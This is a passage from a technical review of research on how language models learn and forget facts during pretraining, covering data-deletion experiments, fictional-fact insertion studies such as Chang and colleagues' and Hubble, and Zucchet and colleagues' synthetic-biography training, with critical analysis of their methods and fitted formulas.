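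To locate the difference, Zhang and colleagues reset the layers of the trained models to their earlier values, a few at a time. In models trained on narrative text, resetting the middle layers removed the ability to answer direct questions but did not affect performance on the harder tests, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. When the researchers reset the upper two-thirds and trained the model again on the same narrative text, accuracy on combined facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

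The title overstates the contrast in one respect. The referencing passages still name France and Paris together, so they would add to a co-occurrence count. But London and Rome appear beside France just as often. In the terms of the architect example, the correct answer no longer has a larger share, so the model has to use the rest of the passage. The referencing text may also have helped by giving the model practice at choosing among several names and linking two statements, which the harder tests require.

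These results come from existing models learning a handful of facts, and pretraining from scratch may work differently. Even so, they are a reason to interpret results on PopQA and similar datasets with caution. A model can start answering a direct question correctly after learning only an association between two names. If it later gets the question wrong, a rival association may have become stronger.

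### Removing facts from one language

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (September 2026) ran a cleaner version of the deletion experiment. It aimed to measure how many facts a model carries over from English to Persian. It took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training separate copies on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English. Each copy's Persian text had different sentences removed.

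The test covered 500 facts. For each, the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than any of four false ones, so guessing would score 20%. In the hard version, the false answers were close alternatives, such as other cities in the region where a person was born. In the easy version, they were random picks from the other answers for the same relation.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, easy |
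|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Subject kept only in neutral filler sentences | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The last row is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Removing nearly 8% of the text at random did not lower accuracy, so having less text cannot explain why accuracy fell when the researchers removed the facts.

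Removing the sentences that named both subject and answer lowered accuracy on the hard version by 6.6 points, although they made up only 0.6% of the text. Removing the subject's other sentences lowered it by a further 7.6 points. The researchers' explanation is that some of these probably stood next to a sentence that named the answer. Others may have offered indirect clues, such as where a person studied. Counting only sentences that name both subject and answer would miss both kinds, but counting documents or chunks that name both would catch many of them.

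Accuracy was lower when the subject's name appeared only in filler sentences that said nothing about the fact than when it did not appear at all. This fits the finding that co-occurrence matters more than mentions of the subject, but the filler repeated a limited set of templates, and such repetition can itself harm a model.

Some knowledge did transfer from English. When the subject was absent from the Persian text, the model got 39.9% of facts right in Persian if it got them right in English, and 24.4% if it didn't. For the English-only model, the two figures were nearly equal, at 27.5% and 24.1%. Transfer was close to chance for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and reached 51% for those with 1 to 10 million. However, the researchers did not change the English text, so this link with frequency is a correlation. The frequent subjects were mostly internationally famous, while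 many of the rare ones were Iranian.

### Model size and topic frequency

Other recent work fits a formula to many models instead of changing the training text of one. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored every reference from 0 to 1 for whether it existed, how accurate its details were and how relevant it was. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average score followed an S-shaped curve:

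score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.46 on one with 100,000. A model needs about twice as many parameters to make up for a tenfold drop in the number of works.

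Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to limited capacity. In their account, a model has to store many facts in overlapping form, and interference erases the less frequent ones first. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it.

The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Part of the remaining 40% must come from differences in training, since models of equal size differed by up to 0.23 points. According to the abstract, the formula explains 74% to 94% of the variation within a single model family, but those fits used only three to six model sizes per family.

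The number of works on a topic is also an indirect measure of how often the training text repeats a fact, because it partly reflects how many facts there are to choose from. A model asked to name ten references on climate change can pick from 1.2 million works and will tend to choose the famous ones. There are only 32 works to pick from on school dropout prevention in rural areas. The second task would be harder even if every paper appeared in the training text equally often.

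Citation counts offer a better comparison. The real papers named by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a median of 2,419 citations, while those named by the 405-billion-parameter version had a median of 806. This suggests that larger models can recall papers that are mentioned less often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that only controlled pretraining could show whether frequency is the cause.

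### When the prompt contradicts the memory

If repetition strengthens a fact, models should also be more likely to answer with a frequent fact when the prompt contradicts it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller tested this in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) by repeating an earlier study on 31 models. Their prompts included a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland.

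Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory more often when the country's name was more common. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest models in the study, did not show this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals well, or that the study's measure of frequency may not match the training text.

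Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, that frequency could make little difference because nearly every answer followed the prompt. With the standard question, the 14-billion-parameter model almost never gave the true capital, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave it only 2.1% of the time. When an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question, both models named the true capital about 95% of the time, so a wrong answer to the standard question did not mean that the model had lost the fact.

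This study uses the frequencies of single country names in general text, so it provides no direct evidence about co-occurrence. But it does show how much an apparent effect of frequency can depend on the wording of the test.

### What the deletions leave open

The two deletion experiments are strong evidence that text about a fact causes recall of it, and the Persian experiment shows that sentences naming both subject and answer contribute. Neither experiment isolates the effect of repetition, because deleting a passage also removes a wording of the fact and other information about the subject, and changes how often the answer appears with the subject relative to other terms.

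None of these studies randomly assigned real facts to different co-occurrence counts. To do so, researchers would first have to remove the existing passages about, say, 1,200 obscure facts from a corpus. They could then randomly assign each fact to return in 10, 100 or 1,000 passages, and randomly choose whether a wrong answer appears with the subject a tenth as often as the correct one or ten times as often. This would create six groups of 200 facts. Every group would need the same number of wordings, and varied filler about each subject would have to keep the total mentions of subjects equal across groups.

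It is easier to control the number of repetitions by inserting made-up facts into a training run, because those facts appear nowhere else in the corpus. An experiment that randomly assigned real facts to conditions would also need to test the model at many checkpoints. Both deletion experiments compared only fully trained models, so they show what it takes for a model to know a fact at the end of training, but not whether more repetition makes it less likely to forget the fact during training.

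## Inserting made-up facts into real pretraining runs

A made-up fact appears in the training text only where researchers insert it, so they know exactly when and how often the model trains on it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and added passages about fictional entities to some batches. The probability a model gave to the facts in a passage rose within a few dozen steps of training on it, then fell as the model trained on other text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, later inserted text into complete training runs, which shows how much of it a model still recalls at the end.

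### Resuming a run with extra text

To continue an OLMo run as if it had never stopped, researchers need the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages from recent batches, the current point in the learning-rate schedule, and the text the model would have read next. In Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025), co-author Minjoon Seo explains that the team chose OLMo because other models of sufficient quality lacked public training data and intermediate checkpoints.

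Chang and colleagues used an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each of two models. The 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoints came from steps 40,000, 113,000 and 339,000, after 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoints came from similar points. The researchers then continued training all six on the same text, which none of them had been trained on before because it came from step 360,000 onwards of the original run.

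GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by the statesmen Zorgon and Calidus. GPT-4 was told to start and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns, so the passages link facts to names more explicitly than most real articles do.

Each passage followed one of three schedules, with 40 passages per schedule:

- **Once:** the model read the passage at step 0 only.
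- **Verbatim:** it read the same passage ten times, at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
- **Paraphrased:** it read the passage at the same ten steps, but in different words each time.

Training then continued without further insertions until step 2,500. Each schedule had its own 40 passages, so some differences between schedules may come from the passages themselves.

### Three kinds of probe

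For every passage, Chang and colleagues wrote 15 cloze prompts, which they call probes. They measured the log probability of the phrase that completes each one. There are three types, with five of each per passage:

| Type | What it tests | End of the prompt | Correct phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | a sentence copied from the passage | "significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
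| Semantic | the same sentence in other words | "substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Composition | a conclusion from several sentences | "one of Mars' moons, namely" | "Deimos" |

The types are less distinct than their names suggest. In one composition probe about Mars, the government sped up a transition in the democratic system, which is close to a paraphrase of a single sentence in the passage. Some of the correct phrases also aren't facts in the usual sense. One memorisation probe ends in "Mars' inhabitants", and a model could assign that phrase a fairly high probability from the rest of the sentence alone.

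### Measuring the rise and the fall

The log probability of the correct phrase does not peak immediately after the model reads a passage. The optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over many steps, so the log probability keeps rising for a while. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest value in the next 50 steps. They call the step where it occurs the local acquisition maximum. If ℓ(t) is the log probability at step t, and the model reads the passage for the i-th time at step tᵢ, then:

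local acquisition maximum mᵢ = the step t with the highest ℓ(t), where tᵢ < t ≤ tᵢ + 50

Effectivity is the rise from just before the exposure to that maximum:

effectivity = ℓ(mᵢ) − ℓ(tᵢ)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last maximum. With N exposures, the first of them at step t₁:

retainability(t) = [ℓ(m_N + t) − ℓ(t₁)] / [ℓ(m_N) − ℓ(t₁)]

Suppose a phrase's log probability starts at −8.0 and rises to −7.2 after the first exposure, so the effectivity of that exposure is 0.8. After ten exposures the log probability peaks at −5.0, and 500 steps later it has fallen to −6.2. The total gain was 3.0, of which 1.8 remains, so retainability is 60%.

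In this example, the phrase's probability rises from 0.03% to 0.67% and then falls to 0.20%. The phrase may never become the top answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the answers the models generate, so their experiment doesn't measure how many facts the models gain or lose.

Using the maximum as a starting point also makes the gain look larger and the first part of the decline look steeper, because the highest of 50 readings tends to include some favourable noise. Probes about passages left out of training would measure this effect, but all 120 passages went into the training text.

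### What a single exposure adds

The log probability rose after every exposure and fell between exposures. With ten exposures, the gains built up because the model trained on the passage again before the previous gain had disappeared. Memorisation probes improved most, followed by semantic and then composition probes. When the model trained on paraphrases, the gap between memorisation and semantic probes almost vanished.

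The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. Effectivity was also greater in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Chang and colleagues gave the middle checkpoints of both models the same learning rate to make this comparison fair.

Effectivity did not improve as training progressed. A 7-billion-parameter model that had read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one that had read 177 billion. Part of the reason could have been the learning rate, which had fallen from 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ at the early checkpoint to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ at the late one. However, effectivity still did not improve when all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate. (These extra runs used much smaller batches to save computation.)

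This suggests that a longer run teaches a model more facts by giving it more exposures, without making each exposure more effective. The early checkpoint of the smaller model was an exception. Its log probabilities fluctuated so much that most of its results did not fit a forgetting curve, which could mean that a small model needs more training before it can learn new facts steadily.

### How quickly the gain fades

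Chang and colleagues found that retainability falls along a straight line when they plot it against the logarithm of the number of steps. The slope is the decay constant, a:

retainability(t₂) ≈ retainability(t₁) − a × log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Schedule and probe | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, memorisation | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
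| Verbatim, semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Verbatim, composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased, memorisation | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased, semantic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased, composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their other results show that it must be 10. For verbatim memorisation at the middle checkpoint, they estimate that the gain reaches zero at a "log(Tokens)" of 11.02. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each. With a natural logarithm, the gain would reach zero after only 61,000 tokens, far less than a single batch, but it was still visible hundreds of steps later.

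Multiplying the number of steps by ten therefore removes a share of the peak gain equal to the decay constant. With constants of 0.14 to 0.26, that is 14 to 26 percentage points. A hundred times as many steps removes 28 to 52 points. For the middle checkpoint with verbatim repetition, the fitted lines give:

| Steps after the peak | Memorisation (a = 0.25) | Composition (a = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
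| 10 | 85% | 74% |
| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 34% |
| 10,000 (beyond the data) | 10% | 14% |

For most of the period Chang and colleagues observed, the model had kept no larger a share of its gains on composition probes than on memorisation probes. They conclude that composition is more robust to forgetting because its decay constant is smaller, but its fitted line also starts lower and doesn't cross the memorisation line until after 1,000 steps.

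Forgetting slowed at the late checkpoint, at least with verbatim repetition, because of the learning rate. When all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate, the decay constant for verbatim memorisation was 0.29 at the early checkpoint, 0.30 at the middle one and 0.35 at the late one. A model near the end of its run therefore seems to retain new facts longer because each batch changes its weights less, not because it has become better at storing facts.

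The formula fitted to retainability is linear in the logarithm of time, so it is not a power law, although Chang and colleagues call it one in the paper. A power law would have the form c × t⁻ᵇ, which approaches zero without reaching it, whereas the fitted formula reaches zero and then turns negative. They dropped the term from the abstract in the conference proceedings.

The difference between a power law and the fitted formula matters for rare facts. A power law that matches the memorisation line at 10 and 1,000 steps would leave 19% of the gain after 25,000 steps and 9% after a million, while the fitted formula leaves none at either point. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the observed period. At 100 steps, for example, the power law gives 54% and the fitted formula gives 60%.

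### Verbatim and paraphrased repetition

Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrased repetition, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two schedules had reached a similar level. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the decay constant was lower with paraphrases in seven of the nine comparisons, equal in one and higher in one.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models perform better when developers remove duplicate documents from the training text. A model trained repeatedly on the same wording may learn that exact wording better than the fact it expresses.

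Paraphrases do not consistently have an advantage, however. At the middle checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, memorisation and semantic gains faded faster with paraphrases (decay constants of 0.26 for both) than with verbatim repetition (0.24 and 0.22). In the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller batches, the decay constants were almost the same for paraphrases and verbatim repetition.

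The paraphrases may also have contained less information. GPT-4 was instructed to paraphrase "clearly and concisely", and in the published example it omitted the sentence about the wellbeing of Mars's inhabitants, even though one of the memorisation probes tests that fact. A model trained on the paraphrased schedule may therefore have read some of the tested facts fewer than ten times. This would reduce the gains without necessarily changing how fast they fade.

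### Smaller batches

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each passage then made up a larger part of its batch, and effectivity rose. Forgetting also accelerated. For verbatim memorisation, the estimated time until the gain disappears was:

| Checkpoint | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 102 billion tokens (24,000 steps) | 8.7 billion tokens (33,000 steps) |
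| Middle | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) | 2.8 billion tokens (11,000 steps) |
| Late | 389 billion tokens (93,000 steps) | 4.2 billion tokens (16,000 steps) |

With a batch one-sixteenth the size, the gain at the middle checkpoint disappeared 37 times as fast measured in tokens, but only 2.3 times as fast measured in steps. The two measures differ because the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to process the same amount of text. At the early checkpoint, the gain lasted for more steps with the smaller batch.

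Tokens are the relevant unit for a developer, because the frequency of a fact in the corpus determines how many tokens separate its appearances. Measured in tokens, larger batches help the model retain what it learns, but they also weaken the effect of each exposure. Chang and colleagues didn't train two models with different batch sizes on the same long stretch of text to see which one knew more at the end.

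The smaller-batch runs also started with a fresh optimiser state and kept the learning rate of the larger batches, so batch size was not the only difference. With only two batch sizes, the experiment can't show whether the benefit continues beyond 2,048 sequences.

LMEnt's batches were only an eighth of the size of the smaller batches here, so fast fading may account for some of its turnover.

### The learnability threshold

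Chang and colleagues use the fading times to suggest why models fail to learn rare facts. Ai2 lists the idea among the study's takeaways, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each exposure to a fact raises the log probability of the answer.
2. The gain fades and disappears completely after some time, τ.
3. If the fact appears again before τ has passed, the new gain adds to what is left of the old one. After enough exposures, the answer becomes probable enough for the model to produce it.
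4. If the fact appears again only after τ has passed, nothing is left to add to. Every exposure starts from the original level, however long training lasts.

The model would therefore never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than τ, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. If τ were 105 billion tokens, a fact would need to appear about 56 times, evenly spaced, in the 5.93 trillion tokens of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run.

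The estimate of τ is fragile because it comes from extending a line fitted to about 1,500 steps of forgetting as far as 25,000 steps, so a small change in the slope moves the end point a long way. If 35% of the gain remains after 1,000 steps, a decay constant of 0.20 puts τ at about 56,000 steps, and one of 0.30 puts it at about 15,000. If forgetting followed a power law, there would be no threshold. Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and will probably vary between types of fact.

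The third step also needs more than the formula provides. Suppose that every exposure adds the same amount E, and that the same share r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. The gain just before each exposure then levels off at:

E × r / (1 − r)

With the fitted line for verbatim memorisation at the middle checkpoint, the results are:

| Steps between exposures | Share that survives, r | Gain levels off at |
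|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1.5 × E |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.54 × E |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.11 × E |
| 25,000 | 0% | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the gain levels off, at a higher level for more frequent facts. Whether the model can recall a fact then depends on how large a gain its answer needs. Recall would therefore rise gradually with frequency, as the studies of real facts found, rather than jump at a sharp cut-off. The levels in the table look too low to explain how models learn common facts, so repeated exposures over a long run probably make a gain more durable. Ten exposures within 900 steps are too few to show this.

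Real facts also don't appear at regular intervals. If a fact appears at random, with an average gap of τ, about 63% of the gaps are shorter than τ. Even if the average gap is three times τ, 28% of the gaps are shorter than τ. A model could therefore temporarily learn a fact whose average gap is longer than the threshold if several appearances fall close together.

The rare facts that LMEnt learned fit the hypothesis if spacing is measured in tokens, but some may not if it is measured in steps. Within one interval of 20,000 steps, the model gained 8% of the facts with only 1 to 10 shared chunks. Evenly spaced, those chunks would be 2,000 to 20,000 steps apart, or 66 million to 655 million tokens. Chang and colleagues' estimates of the threshold τ for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model range from about 3,000 to 32,000 steps, or 13 billion to 135 billion tokens, excluding the unstable early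 checkpoint.

A better test would use facts whose subject and answer share only one chunk in Wikipedia. The LMEnt model read each of these chunks about once every 109,000 steps, a far longer interval than any of the estimates in steps for the smaller OLMo model. If it knew these facts more often than guessing would explain, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least with these values of τ. The 8% figure isn't enough to tell, because it includes facts with several shared chunks and answers the model may have guessed. Researchers could compare the single-chunk facts with facts from the same relations whose subject and answer never share a chunk.

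The threshold also doesn't explain why LMEnt lost facts that it had just read about again.

### Random numbers of copies in Hubble

Chang and colleagues followed each passage for at most 2,500 steps. Wei and colleagues trained their Hubble models from scratch, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a perturbed model on the same text with insertions.

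The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, and questions with answers from test sets such as PopQA. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though the smaller sets used only some of these counts. All copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Before inserting anything, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer items and dropped short items that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

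Naturally frequent facts may also be easier to guess than rare ones, which confounds any comparison between them. With random assignment, an item with 64 copies is no easier to guess, on average, than one with none, so the copies must have caused any difference in recall. This holds even for the PopQA questions, which ask about real facts. Other documents may state those facts in different words, but random assignment should spread those documents evenly across the groups.

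In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of a PopQA question with its answer raised accuracy. The test used the same question as the inserted text, so the models may only have learned to complete that particular string.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model's prediction error reveals which texts it has read. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower error than a randomly chosen text that they left out, so 0.5 means chance. For the invented biographies, after 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

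| Copies | 8B, perturbed | 1B, perturbed | 8B, standard (read none of them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The larger model needed fewer copies. Among the LMEnt models, all much smaller than 8 billion parameters, size made little difference for rare facts. However, Hubble's test measures memory for text rather than for facts.

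Four copies in 500 billion tokens are on average more than 100 billion tokens apart, which is about Chang and colleagues' estimate of τ for verbatim memorisation. The score of 0.65 still doesn't refute the learnability threshold, because in many cases the model could have kept part of the gain from the last copy alone. With random placement, that copy comes on average about 100 billion tokens before the end of training.

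With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the text less well than those trained on 100 billion in nearly all the tests. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. When there were 256 copies, they were on average about 190 steps apart in the shorter run and 930 in the longer one.

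Dilution clearly occurs, but this comparison doesn't show that relative frequency alone determines recall. A longer run also widens the gaps between copies and leaves more training after the last one. A stricter test would compare 16 copies in 100 billion tokens with 80 copies in 500 billion. If only relative frequency mattered, recall would be the same.

Chang and colleagues suggest that larger and more diverse corpora help because they bring more facts within the learnability threshold. This works only if the added text mentions those facts, because text about other things dilutes them and makes the gaps between mentions longer.

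### Early and late insertions

Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. They tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on the items with 256 copies. A model's memory of these items improved while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended and then declined.

When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them after another 36,000 steps and 75 billion tokens. This roughly agrees with Chang and colleagues' estimates for verbatim memorisation in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the gain disappears after 40 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint and 60 billion at the late one. The agreement is encouraging because it comes from a complete run with a different model, though a failed test doesn't prove that no trace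 remains in the weights.

The final model retained more of the made-up facts when the copies were inserted in the last quarter of training than when the same copies were spread throughout. The learning rate in that quarter was at most a quarter of its peak, so each copy had a weaker effect, but slower forgetting and less time to forget evidently outweighed this.

Copies inserted within a quarter of the run were also four times as close together as the same number spread through the whole run. This may partly explain why late insertions lasted better than spread-out copies. It can't explain why they lasted better than early insertions, which were equally concentrated.

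### Recalling a text and recalling a fact

The Hubble curves that show memory declining come from two tests of exact wording. One measures how well the model predicts a Wikipedia passage. The other checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence in its training data than to a paraphrase of it. A model could fail both tests and still have learned the information in the text.

The biographies test more directly whether the model learned facts. Each gives an invented person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier, always in that order. Wei and colleagues could prompt the model with the biography up to the missing detail, the name and nationality, or only the name.

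When prompted with the full preceding text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about biographies that appeared 16 times in its training data. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name. For example, it could complete the identifier at the end of a biography but could not produce it from the name, because it had learned the identifier as a continuation of the text.

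Other models were trained on a different paraphrase of each biography every time it appeared. When shown the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, provided each biography had appeared many times in training. Varied wording thus helped the model recall the facts, though it made the original text harder to recall. This benefit depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't generate the details at all.

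Models of both sizes trained on reworded MMLU questions with their answers did no better than chance on the original questions. On WinoGrande, a test of which of two things a sentence refers to, changing the format between training and testing was enough to cause failure. When the training text had the questions as multiple choice but the test was fill-in-the-blank, adding more copies could lower accuracy.

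The biographies also show that co-occurrence does not fully explain recall. Every detail appears with the person's name in the same number of documents, so a count of shared documents predicts equal recall for all of them. But when the models saw only the name and nationality and had to choose from a list, they picked the correct occupation less than half the time, even for the most repeated biographies, and were almost always right about most other details. When they had to generate the answer, details near the end of the biography were generally harder, except for email addresses, which may be easier to recall if they resemble the person's name. Nationality can also be partly guessed from the name, since even the standard models, which had read none of the biographies, could often infer it.

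## Training on artificial biographies

In the Hubble runs, invented biographies and other insertions made up less than a thousandth of the training text. When a model trains only on invented biographies, researchers control which facts are in the training text and how often each one appears. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way in *How do language models learn facts?* The models learned almost nothing about individual people for a long period before they began to recall facts about them. Further training on a second set of people quickly damaged the models' knowledge of the first set.

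### How the biographies are made

Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and current city. A program draws the attributes at random, writes one sentence for each using one of 25 templates, and shuffles the sentences. For every person, Zucchet and colleagues reserved five of the templates for testing, so a model could not answer correctly just by repeating a training sentence.

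Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before the answer, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". The researchers could therefore measure a model's knowledge directly from its prediction error on the answers. A model that has learned only that there are 200 equally likely universities gives each a probability of 0.5%, so its error is ln 200, or about 5.3. Zucchet and colleagues call the average of these errors over the six attributes the no-knowledge baseline, which a model can beat only by learning something about individuals.

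Their standard model had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, so each person appeared about 32 times.

### Three phases

Learning followed the same course in nearly every run:

1. The model quickly learns the overall statistics, such as which universities exist and how common each one is. Its error falls to the no-knowledge baseline.
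2. The error stays at the baseline, and accuracy stays near zero. This is the plateau.
3. The model starts to connect people with their own attributes, and accuracy climbs.

The pattern persisted when Zucchet and colleagues changed the learning rate, batch size or model size (up to 400 million parameters). It also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention layers.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Since the batch size stayed the same, the model left the plateau after training on roughly the same number of biographies per person. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the reason is statistical, since one biography cannot show that a degree in statistics belongs to James Frida Zhu in particular. The model needs several biographies of the same person to learn this, and they appear half as often if there are twice as many people.

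### What changes during the plateau

Earlier research suggests that when a trained model recalls such a fact, an early attention layer combines the parts of the name, feed-forward layers supply facts about that person, and a late attention layer carries the requested fact to the position where the model predicts the answer. Until the late attention layer can do this, the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name, so the feed-forward layers learn little about the person.

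If this account is right, a model that starts with good attention patterns should learn faster. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then trained a new model from the same initial weights. At every step, they replaced the new model's attention patterns with those that one of the checkpoints produced for the same text, and left the new model to learn everything else.

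Later checkpoints generally provided better patterns, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that show what type of answer is coming, and little to the name. Its attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

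The patching experiment is good evidence that attention patterns limit the speed of learning, because the researchers changed the patterns but kept the text the same. The evidence about which connection matters is weaker, because it comes only from observing the model's attention.

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model learns to use names late because phrases such as "holds a degree in" appear in far more biographies than any one name does, so it first learns which answers go with those phrases. In their biography experiment, a model on the plateau gave a narrower range of answers to each template than at the end of training, as this explanation predicts.

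The plateau may matter less for a new fact in an ordinary pretraining run. The OLMo models that Chang and colleagues trained on fictional passages improved after a single exposure, presumably because they had already developed the attention patterns for recall.

### Uneven distributions and a warm-up

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this with a power law, in which the chance of drawing the i-th person is proportional to:

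i^−α

When α is 0, everyone appears equally often, which would be 32 times each in the standard run. When α is 0.6, the most common person in that run would appear nearly 10,000 times and the rarest about 13 times.

An uneven distribution shortened the plateau, most of all when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Frequent repetition of a few people helps the model build its recall circuit, which then works for everyone else. After the plateau, unevenness slows learning, because most of the remaining facts concern people who seldom appear. If α is too high, the model also overfits to the few people who appear most often. The distribution that led to the most knowledge at the end of training was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

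Changing which people a model trains on over time can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained a model on a small subset of people to get past the plateau, then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the model reached 94.9% accuracy. To check whether training on fewer people would do as well, they trained another model evenly on 83,000 of them. It learned 97.7% of those people's attributes, but that is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

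Zucchet and colleagues argue that the final model does not retain data it read before the end of the plateau. Counting exposures could therefore be misleading, because the model's chances of recalling facts about two people with the same number of biographies could differ greatly depending on when those biographies appeared.

### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people absent from its training data. The ideal response is to spread probability over all possible answers, which gives an error equal to the no-knowledge baseline. The model did this during the plateau. Shortly afterwards, when it began to recall facts about people in the training data, its error on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

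An error above the baseline means the model is confident in wrong answers. For example, if a model gives one wrong university a probability of 60% and divides the rest equally among the other 199, the correct one gets 0.2%, and the error is 6.2 instead of 5.3. The model has apparently learned that a name determines a university, and applies this even to names it has never seen. This may partly explain why deployed models give confident wrong answers about obscure people.

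On average, the model was less confident about people absent from its training text than about people in it. Its probabilities therefore partly indicate whether a person was in that text, but not reliably enough to identify every invented answer.

### New people damage old facts

Zucchet and colleagues continued training the standard model on new people only, to test how learning new facts affects recall of old ones. Recall of facts about the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Some old answers remained correct even when the average error was close to the no-knowledge baseline.

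The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention by training it on 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then on some new ones.

Further training the model on people already in its training data was much less harmful. In one run, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people, and the model got about half of the less frequent group's attributes right. Extra training on that group raised this to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

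Chang and colleagues found much slower forgetting, but they added a few passages to otherwise ordinary text. In the biography experiment, the earlier people disappeared from the training text all at once. Mixing some of their biographies back in, a method called replay, did not prevent the initial drop, but it helped the model recover part of what it had lost.

### Why the old facts drift, and what replay changes

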